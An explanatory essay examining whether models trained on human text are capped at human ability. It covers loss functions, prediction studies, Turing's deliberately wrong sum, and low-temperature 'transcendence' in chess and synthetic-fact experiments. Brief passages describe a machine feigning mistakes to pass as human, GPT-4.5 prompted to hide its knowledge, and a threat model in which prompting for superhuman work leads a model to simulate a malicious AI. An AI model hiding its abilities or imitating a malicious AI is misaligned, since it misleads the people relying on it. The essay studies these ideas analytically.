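# Is Human Reasoning a Sound Benchmark for AI Trained on Human Data?

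## The argument and the four roles it gives to humans

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what comes before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, which owe most of their abilities to books, web pages, computer code and other text that people wrote. Many people conclude that because a model learns from human writing, human intelligence is the target of its training, the standard testers should measure it against, and the limit of what it can achieve. Whether this follows depends partly on how developers train and test the models.

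### Training and testing

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens through the model, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on what chatbots report about themselves. At each point in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues a text rather than answering it. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, a base model given one quiz question may produce another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training text.

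Those later stages, which use chosen examples, human ratings or checked results, are called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two versions: reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score reflects what people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and programming and where the score depends on whether the output is correct. *What Broke & Why* explains that a program checks this by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against a set of tests. A solution that passes earns the full score even if no person would have written it.

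A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare systems. Testers often add a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. "Benchmark" can also mean, more loosely, a standard for judging something, and human reasoning might be a benchmark for AI in this sense.

### The ceiling claim and the steps behind it

Connor Blake put the conclusion as a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. He asked how an AI could get smarter than humans if language models learn from human writings: "Would it not just asymptotically approach human intelligence levels?" He allowed that a model might improve as it drew more out of its training set, "but the training set also only knows so much."

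In a follow-up, Blake gave two reasons. The first was that text captures little of the thinking that produced it. A CT scan can find a tumour but lacks the resolution to show which gene mutated, and a model that has only the words may similarly be unable to recover the thought. The second was that people make mistakes and understand the world incompletely, so a model that learns about causes by predicting people seemed unlikely to produce new concepts in mathematics or science. Blake did not claim to have proved anything, and he asked what theory he was missing. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with a conversation at a housewarming party with someone who held the same view, then rejects it.

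The ceiling claim, then, is the claim that a model trained on human data cannot become more capable than the people who produced the data. Its supporters seldom write out the argument for it, but it appears to go like this:

1. Developers train language models to reproduce text that people wrote.
2. So human intelligence is the target of the training.
3. So human reasoning is the right measure of a model.
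4. So human ability is the limit of what a model can reach.

The opening premise is roughly true of pretraining, if we ignore the difference between predicting a text and imitating its writer. It is much less true of training on checked answers. But the main problem is that each inference the argument draws with "so" needs an unstated premise.

The step from human text to human intelligence assumes that matching what people wrote means matching the minds that wrote it. Blake's own comparison is evidence against that assumption, since a model could match a thin record and still fall well short of the mind behind it. Text can also contain more than its writer understood. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws that govern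 them. A model that had to predict his next entry for Mars would do better the more accurately it predicted the planet's position.

Moving from the target to the measure requires assuming that people who use a model want whatever its trainers aimed at. But an engineer who asks for the load on a beam wants the right figure, not the one a typical person would write down. The inference from a measure to a limit fails for measures in general. For example, engineers rate engines in horsepower even though an engine can outpull a horse.

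Blake's version is harder to dismiss than this because it skips the middle steps. He argues directly that human text limits how capable a model can become, since the text contains only so much. But he claims that no method of training on human data can overcome this limit in any field, so a single field in which such a model did better than the people behind its data would refute the general claim. Such a case would not refute the weaker claim that learning from text alone levels off near the ability of the best writers, at least in fields where the text is all there is to go on. His point about resolution is a decent reason to believe this weaker claim, but it gives little support to the stronger one.

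The argument also assumes, though the numbered steps do not show it, that people reason well enough for human reasoning to serve as the measure of a model. When most people get a problem wrong, a model can match them only by being wrong too. Experiments are needed to show how often people get problems wrong, but the argument already faces some difficulty. Blake counts human error as a reason to expect a ceiling, yet the same error is a reason not to use people as the standard, because the more mistakes the source contains, the more room a model has to do better than it.

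### Source, target, yardstick and ceiling

The argument gives people four roles and treats them as one. People are the source of the data, the target of the training, the standard for judging the result and the upper limit on how good it can be. A small example can show that these roles are distinct.

Suppose a girl learns chess entirely from her uncle, who is a weak player. She may be trying to win games rather than to play like him, so he need not be her target. Even if she admires him and does try to play like him, her chess club will still rate her only on wins and losses, so he can be her target without being the yardstick. If her family judges her progress by her games against him, he becomes the yardstick as well, but she could still win every game.

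This example settles only a point of logic. It does not show that language models are like the girl, who has a lot to work with besides her uncle's play. She knows the rules, which determine whether a position is checkmate regardless of what he thinks. She can also look one move further ahead than he does and find other opponents. If she had only a record of his moves and no way to tell the good ones from the bad, his weakness would matter far more. A defender of the ceiling claim has to argue that language models are in something like that position.

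Even then the outcome is not obvious. Each of the Maia chess programs learned from human games at one fixed rating. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* believes, "to the best of my knowledge", that at least the weaker programs play much better than the games they learned from. This is a recollection, but such a result would be relevant evidence.

With language models, the target also changes from one stage of training to the next. In pretraining, it is the next token in a text, which a person usually wrote. In training on human feedback, it is an answer that people prefer. People then serve as judges rather than examples, and a judge may well recognise a better proof or a clearer letter than she could have written. In training with verifiable rewards, the target is an answer that passes the check. Testers choose the yardstick separately, and they can score a model against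 correct answers, other models or a human baseline, however the developers trained it.

### Turing's addition sum

The use of humans as a benchmark for machines is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the form that later became standard, the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human one.

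Typed messages keep bodies and voices out of the test. Turing wrote that he did not wish to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. His specimen dialogue, however, implies a different kind of penalty. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

The correct sum is 105721. A person who forgot to carry the one into the hundreds column would get the wrong answer Turing gives. He does not mention the error, but a later passage suggests that he made it on purpose. He observes there that an interrogator could set arithmetic problems and a machine would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy", so a machine programmed to play the game would make deliberate mistakes.

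Arithmetic provides what philosophers and psychologists call a normative standard, a standard of correctness that does not depend on how people perform. An immediate 105721 is the better answer by that standard but the worse one in the imitation game, where a machine that can add has to hide that ability.

Turing was aware of the difficulty. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He then asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built that played the game well anyway. On this view, success in the game counts in a machine's favour, but failure means very little. Anyone who treats unlikeness to people as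 a lack of ability goes further than Turing did.

The problem now arises in practice. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version with 284 participants and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had only some background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, interrogators picked it as the human 36% of the time. With a longer prompt they picked it 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The longer prompt described a slangy, introverted 19-year-old and included the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." The experimenters also delayed every reply, much like Turing's 30-second pause, by about 0.3 seconds per character to mimic typing and by a further random interval to mimic thought.

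It is hard to say how much of the gain came from feigned ignorance. The delays applied under both prompts, so they cannot explain the difference, but the longer prompt changed the model's punctuation, tone and length of reply as well as its apparent knowledge. The interrogators' stated reasons are more direct evidence. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, and one interrogator chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know." The weaker performers' scores also did not track ability. GPT-4o, a language model given the brief prompt, passed for human in 21% of its games, while ELIZA, a far less capable 1960s chatbot that follows a few hand-written rules, did so in 23%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

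Turing also responded to an earlier version of the ceiling claim. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her limit comes from the people who give the orders and Blake's from the people who write the text, but on both views the machine returns only what people have put into it. Turing thought this kind of view wrongly assumes that anyone who has a fact in mind sees all its consequences at once, and so overlooks the work of deriving them. He also doubted that people could meet the same standard of originality, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught.

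His own proposal was to build a simple machine and teach it, partly with reward signals that make it more likely to repeat what it has just done. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". The words in parentheses allow for a pupil that does better than its teacher. For example, a teacher who makes mistakes in addition can still train a pupil to add correctly if a calculator marks the answers.

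## What predicting human text asks of a model

What a model gains in pretraining by predicting the next token more accurately depends on how the training procedure scores its predictions.

### The penalty for a wrong prediction

Suppose a text begins "It rained all" and a model has to predict the next token. The model spreads a total probability of 1 over its whole vocabulary, which for OpenAI's GPT-2 holds about 50,000 tokens. Say it gives 1/2 to "day", 1/4 to "night" and 1/8 to "week", and divides the remaining 1/8 among all the other tokens. The penalty is minus the logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability it gave to the true next token. That makes the penalty 1 if the next token is "day", 2 if it is "night" and 3 if it is "week". For a token with a probability of 1/1,024, the penalty would be 10.

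Researchers call this penalty the loss. After each batch of text, a method called gradient descent works out how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the loss, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of that average. A model with losses of 1, 2 and 3 on three tokens has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

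A model cannot lower its average loss by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose "day" and "night" each come next half the time after similar text. A model that gives 1/2 to each has an average loss of 1. If it gave 0.9 to "day" and 0.1 to "night", its loss would be about 0.15 half the time and 3.32 the other half, an average of about 1.74. It can get below 1 only by using more information, such as an earlier sentence that mentions a sunset. The lowest possible loss therefore depends on how much information the earlier text contains about what comes next. The formula does not include the writer's intelligence, and a model that already predicts as well as a person would still lower its loss by predicting better.

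### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, uses this last point to argue against the idea of a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks readers to imagine being in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text limits how difficult the job can be.

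One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer of the entry "8633, 89, 97" can start with 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. He does not expect a GPT, one of OpenAI's language models, to do this for arbitrarily large primes. The example shows only that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A list of hashes, each followed by the passage it came from, would be another example, since a hash is a scrambled code that a computer can easily produce from a passage but cannot feasibly turn back into one.

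Yudkowsky also points to text that took a long time to write. A person may spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, while a model has only a fixed number of processing steps to predict each token. This example seems weaker to the extent that the model can use all the earlier lines and needs to predict only the next token, whereas the writer had to compose the whole verse. The example is stronger when the writer wrote down only the answer and not the work that led to it.

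Other texts record things their writers could not have predicted either. A scientist writing a results section reports what the experiment showed, and a journalist reports what happened that day. The web also holds games between chess engines, which play far better than any person. Even if a person typed out the moves, a model would have to be able to find very strong moves to predict them well.

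Brahe's record of Mars is perhaps the clearest case. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but occasionally it moves backwards for a while. Brahe wrote down what he observed rather than what he expected. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that training would therefore reward a model for working out when these reversals would happen, even though Brahe could not.

### Readers against models

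People are rather bad at predicting text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, a study carried out mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On a website, each player worked through a random passage from a collection of web pages, guessing the single most likely next token and seeing the true one before guessing again. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses, with a mean accuracy of 29%. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reached 56% on the same dataset, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, ended up between 26% and 32%.

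The size of the gap is less certain than it appears. The players had not studied how the models cut text into tokens, many of which are word fragments or punctuation. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether this was because fragments had confused the players or because the filter had removed many rare names, which a model with broad knowledge may predict better than a person.

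The first game also measured only the top guess, while training scores the probability a model gives to the true token. People can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so a second game showed 54 people a passage with two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from the smallest version of GPT-2. Players estimated the probability that a given candidate was the true one, choosing one of 11 values from 1% to 99%. The researchers estimated human perplexity from these answers, and it was worse than the small GPT-2's.

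This second result is weaker evidence. The estimate covers only 120 passages and assumes that all the players would assign the same probabilities. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone bad at putting numbers on their confidence would score poorly even if they understood the passage well. Shlegeris and colleagues call the result reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but not a precise measurement.

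GPT-2 could predict text better than people, even though people wrote much more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. The training loss also counts every token equally. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows the country, but an equal improvement in predicting "capital" after "the" reduces the loss just as much. A model can therefore predict better than people on average by learning many small regularities of style and spelling that take little reasoning.

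The 2022 result shows that models can keep getting better at the training objective after they pass human skill at predicting text. These models had already passed it, and larger ones predicted better still. The result does not show that any of them reasoned better than a person. Also, the players were predicting text that other people had written, whereas the ceiling claim is about the writers, who knew what they were going to say.

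### How much the argument proves

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed in a comment that predicting internet text does not cap out at human level. But Yudkowsky had also called it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit replied that people face an unbounded prediction task too. Brains work partly to reduce errors in their predictions of sensory input, and there is no obvious limit to how well they could do this. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting what a huge number of particle collisions would look like in the detectors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly describes a person as a predictor of the next piece of sense data, at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor.

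Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the specific argument that training on human text limits a model to human ability. He meant only that human-level ability is not enough to do the prediction task perfectly. In a later discussion on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he accepted another reader's interpretation that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi.

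I think this answer succeeds, but it leaves him with a fairly modest claim. If nearly every task can be done better than humans do it, then the fact that text prediction can too is no reason to expect a model to surpass humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult.

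Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting what a person would say, a question that the loss alone cannot settle. For example, to find out how a news story will turn out, we could have the model predict the outcome directly, or have it predict the words of someone thinking it through step by step. If the second method works better, then some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, and may well depend on how good those steps are. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. He expected a model near the theoretical limit to have little use for the human steps, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so experiments would have to settle the question.

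Another exchange under the post concerned a model trained on every human chess game, with all computer games removed. A commenter, titotal, argued that predicting the world champion Magnus Carlsen would take a brilliant understanding of how humans play chess, but that the engine Stockfish would easily beat such a model. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records list the winner first, a user can write that White wins and have a good enough predictor supply the moves. Titotal could not rule out that this would beat the best human player, but still thought it would fall far short of Stockfish. The human ceiling looks most plausible for text like this, where a person chose every token, and less plausible once the text also records which choices worked.

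### What a model learns from the reward

A loss determines what training rewards, but a model may not learn what would earn the most reward. Kulveit observed that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that we can infer very little about their ability to do it from the size of the prize. Models and people both have limited resources, and the least demanding way to predict something may be quite crude.

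Yudkowsky compared a model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. On this view, a model could predict the wrong answer 105621 to Turing's sum because it can add and also knows where people forget to carry. Kulveit thought that the simplest way to predict a systematic error would often be to run the same faulty process that produced it. A random slip, though, might be as hopeless to predict as the lottery. Both kinds of model could have the same loss on Turing's sum, so we could not use the loss to tell which one we had.

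*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports an experimental version of the Brahe example. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws and trained a model to predict each planet's next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point. This should have been easy if the model had learned something like Newtonian mechanics, but its force predictions were poor. The law of gravity that best fitted them made no physical sense and differed between subsets of the data. They conclude that the model behaved as if it had picked up separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

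*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the set-up. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from growing. Their model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton's theory does.

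Prediction can teach a model the underlying physics, but whether it does depends a good deal on the design. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple and general, but they knew what they were looking for, and Newton's law needs only the last two positions to predict the next. A model could also predict the entries in Brahe's journal without Newton's law, because an ellipse fits Mars's orbit very well. A model that found the ellipse would still have found something Brahe did not. *If Anyone Builds It* allows for this gap between what training rewards and what a model learns. It claims only that training on human text can in principle produce a model that surpasses people, and it cites studies of orbit-trained models as a sign that models at the time had not quite reached that point.

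### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher and prominent critic of language models, raises an objection that would apply even to a superb predictor. In training, the text before each prediction comes from the data, but when a model writes, it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. A commenter who found the objection convincing gave the example of a chatbot that wrongly states in a chess analysis that a player has captured the queen, then bases the rest of the analysis on that false position.

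LeCun put this in mathematical form in posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He argues that if *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000. LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller but says it cannot eliminate the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same argument from his slides.

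The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The second assumption matters at least as much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 5% chance of correcting the mistake at each further token. In the long run, it will still be on track about 98% of the time (0.05 divided by 0.051).

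Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, draws the same distinction for systems that use a verifier to check the model's work. If a formula that allows for recovery fits their results better, he writes, then LeCun's algebra is correct but doesn't accurately describe the systems people actually run. Liu and colleagues added noise to their training data to stop errors from accumulating in this way, which is a small example of a remedy.

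Even if LeCun's objection were right, it would not put the limit at human level, because human intelligence plays no part in its formula. A person who got each word right with probability 0.999 and could never revise would also have only a 37% chance of writing a flawless 1,000-word essay. People can write long proofs and programs because they go back and fix mistakes, so the objection is a reason to ask how well a model can correct its own.

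### Asking for someone wiser

If a model predicts text well, a user might try to get better answers by describing a better author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this can safely go. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of cameras will show. The cameras stand for the process that collects text from the world and turns it into training data. A prompt is like a piece of footage, and the model predicts what would most likely come next. For example, a user could supply a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for the report from a year later.

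They conclude that it is essentially impossible to safely obtain anything fully beyond "any conceivable human society" in this way, because of what the model would infer about the author. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to people having written a certain brilliant document, and 1 in 1,000 to a powerful AI having written it. Once the prompt establishes that the document exists, the AI is 100 times more likely than people to be its author. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and the AI might be malicious.

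This limit differs from the ceiling claim because it concerns what a user can get safely, not how capable a model can become. Hubinger and colleagues expect that models may develop abilities above human level. They also warn that asking a model for more than it can deliver adds risk without benefit, since even a model of modest ability could end up imitating a malicious AI. Their limit is very high, as it allows for anything that any conceivable group of people could achieve, which is far more than the people who wrote the training data have achieved so far.

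Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was more optimistic about the method. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 interview, Patel suggested that next-token prediction might let models match people but not surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said you could ask a good enough model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, the model could extrapolate from what it had learned about how ordinary people's thoughts and feelings lead to behaviour. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

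The two positions are closer than they look, since Sutskever's imagined person, however gifted, is still a conceivable human. His reply leaves open whether the extrapolation would work. Prompting a model to write as a great mathematician would does not give it the proof. If it has not learned enough to find one, it will probably write a wrong proof in a confident style. Sutskever offered no test of this, and he has since become more critical of how models generalise. *Ilya Sutskever: From the Age of Scaling to the Age of Research*, a summary of his November 2025 interview with Patel, reports his view that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. Working out what someone wiser than anyone in the data would say seems to require much more generalisation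 than fixing those bugs.

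## How a model can outperform the people who wrote its data

If the people who wrote a model's data make different mistakes or know different things, the model can sometimes outperform all of them by combining what they wrote, without having to simulate someone wiser. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that developers train a language model to mimic a group rather than one person, and that a group can often outperform each of its members.

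### Why exact imitation earns only the average

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines what it would take for a model to outperform its sources. In the paper's setup, one of several experts is picked at random to answer each question, and the model learns to predict these answers. An "expert" is any source of data and may be quite bad at the task. A reward function scores every possible answer, and *R* is the average reward over a set of test questions. The model "transcends" its experts when *R*(model) > max *R*(expert), meaning that its average reward is higher than that of the best single expert.

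This definition compares the model with the people who wrote its data, not with people in general. A chess model trained on beginners' games could meet the definition and still lose to any decent club player.

Suppose training works perfectly, with unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer exactly the probability that the experts gave it on average. When it draws its answers from these probabilities, it behaves as if it picked an expert at random for each question and repeated what that expert would say. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. If three experts score 80%, 60% and 40%, the model scores 60%.

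The ceiling claim is true of a model like this. In fact, a perfect imitator does worse than its best source unless all the sources are equally good. But the proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the model draws its answers in proportion to the probabilities it learned. Both assumptions often fail in practice.

### Low temperature as a vote

The second assumption fails whenever someone changes the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned. At other temperatures, the usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, it squares each probability before rescaling.

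Suppose that every writer answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers, so that each wrong answer gets 10%. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly is also right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives the right answer a weight of 0.16 and the six wrong ones a total of 0.06, so the model is right about 73% of the time. At 0.25 it is right about 98% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right, although no writer did better than 40%.

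Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, although the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. They prove that if a model beats its best expert by always choosing the most probable answer, it also beats that expert at every temperature below some threshold. They then prove that a model can beat its best expert this way when it learns from a single expert who is perfect except that she sometimes answers at random, or from several experts who are each perfect in one area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of those areas.

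The vote can even correct people who are usually wrong. Suppose two writers each give the correct answer 45% of the time. The other 55% of the time, one gives an answer that is too low and the other gives one that is too high. Each writer's most common answer is wrong, but in an equal mixture of the two, the correct answer has a probability of 45% and each wrong answer has only 27.5%.

This depends on writers making different errors. If 50% of writers give the same wrong answer and 40% are right, a model trained on their answers is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never right near zero. People do share errors, because they read the same books and are fooled by the same puzzles, so on some questions a low temperature will make a model worse than the writers it learned from.

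Ordinary prose poses a further difficulty because the vote is over tokens rather than answers. If 40% of writers give the right answer in four equally common wordings and 30% give a wrong answer in identical words, the most probable wording gives the wrong answer. Chess largely avoids this problem because players record moves in a standard notation.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess server, between January and October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on games between people rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The models received each game only as a string of characters giving the moves and then the result, without a board or the rules. To find a model's rating, the researchers had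 it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. It lost any game in which it could not produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. These measurements support what a LessWrong commenter had said from memory about the Maia programs, that training on weak players' games can produce a stronger player.

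To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model with the 1000 cap had played against Stockfish's level 1, and used Stockfish to compare each move with moves the model might have made at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40%, and most of this came from large gains in a few positions. A weak player may play reasonably for a long time and then blunder at a critical moment. Since different players blunder in different ways, the vote tends to remove the blunders.

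The model with the 1500 cap did not beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its data lacked diversity. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' choices varied less in the datasets with higher caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not differ from a 2000 player in the same way. If so, the stronger players' remaining errors would be things that most of them fail to see, and a vote among them would not correct those errors.

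This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from three datasets, and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. A model this small, playing without a board, may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Two models with different caps ended up at about the same level, which is consistent with that possibility.

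Unique positions also complicate the theory. The proofs assume that every expert could have answered every question in the training data, but after about move 15 a model is usually in a position that none of the players in its data reached. With no votes to count, it has to estimate how the players would have voted, which takes some ability to generalise.

In a separate test, language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise outside chess as well, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

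### Writers who know different things

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform its sources. They call the vote "skill denoising". In "skill selection", the model takes each answer from the people who know the subject. In "skill generalization", it combines facts from several sources, none of which had them all.

To test these, they needed facts that a model could not have seen, so they took a network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and replaced its people and places with fictional ones. They then created simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, generated paragraphs of simple sentences from those beliefs, and trained language models on the paragraphs.

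In the denoising test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the others. With 100 such experts, GPT-2 completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, it scored close to 20%, the accuracy of a single expert. The large gain makes sense because about 20 of the 100 experts would agree on the true answer to a given question, while the other 80 would scatter their answers. But Abreu and colleagues made the experts' errors independent, and they accept that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

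Selection can work even when most people share an error, provided those who know better do most of the writing. With two experts *a* and *b*, whoever is better on a question must tend to write more about it. Formally, the average of (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ) over the test questions must be greater than zero, where *r* is the reward an expert would earn on a question and *g* is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote.

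Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture exactly will score 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), even without a low sampling temperature. If they write equally about everything, it scores 60%, and if each writes only 20% of the text in their own field, it scores 42%. The proof that imitation earns only the average assumes that each person answers every question equally often, so it doesn't apply when people write more in the field they know best.

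The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one person is always right, another is always wrong, and the first writes 90% of the text, the condition holds, but the model scores 90% while its best source scores 100%.

Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert who was 90% accurate in an area was nine times as likely to write down a fact there as one who was 10% accurate. At the loosest setting they tested, the ratio was about three. The model's accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their areas. With enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. However, the false facts again seem to have been random for each expert, so some of this accuracy may have come from voting. A harder test would give all the non-experts the same false belief.

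Outside the laboratory, selection probably explains much of what chatbots do well. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, because those are the people who write about them. It also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4 for characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts. The people who write most about conspiracy theories or star signs are often the least accurate, and in those cases selection makes the model's answers less accurate too.

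The generalization test used two-step questions. Suppose one expert knows which firm Ana works for and another knows which city that firm is in. Neither can say which city Ana works in, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, along with 80,000 two-step examples that each fell within one expert's knowledge. They then asked it two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

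The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but got only 34% of the new two-step questions right. Shortcuts based on which names tend to occur together would have scored 20%, so only the other 14 points are evidence that the model combined facts. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, while letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. But Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knew.

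### Better priors and tacit knowledge

Before either of these studies, Cunningham proposed five ways an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. Three of them (noise, specialization and interpolation) roughly match denoising, selection and generalization. The other two are better priors and tacit knowledge.

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data, and it affects which patterns the learner finds. In Cunningham's example, which is close to the one about Brahe's records, a model finds a cycle in the night sky that no astronomer has noticed. He thinks the phrasing of the prompt would then matter. The model would answer the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" as a contemporary astronomer would, but it might give the true position if it had to continue the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

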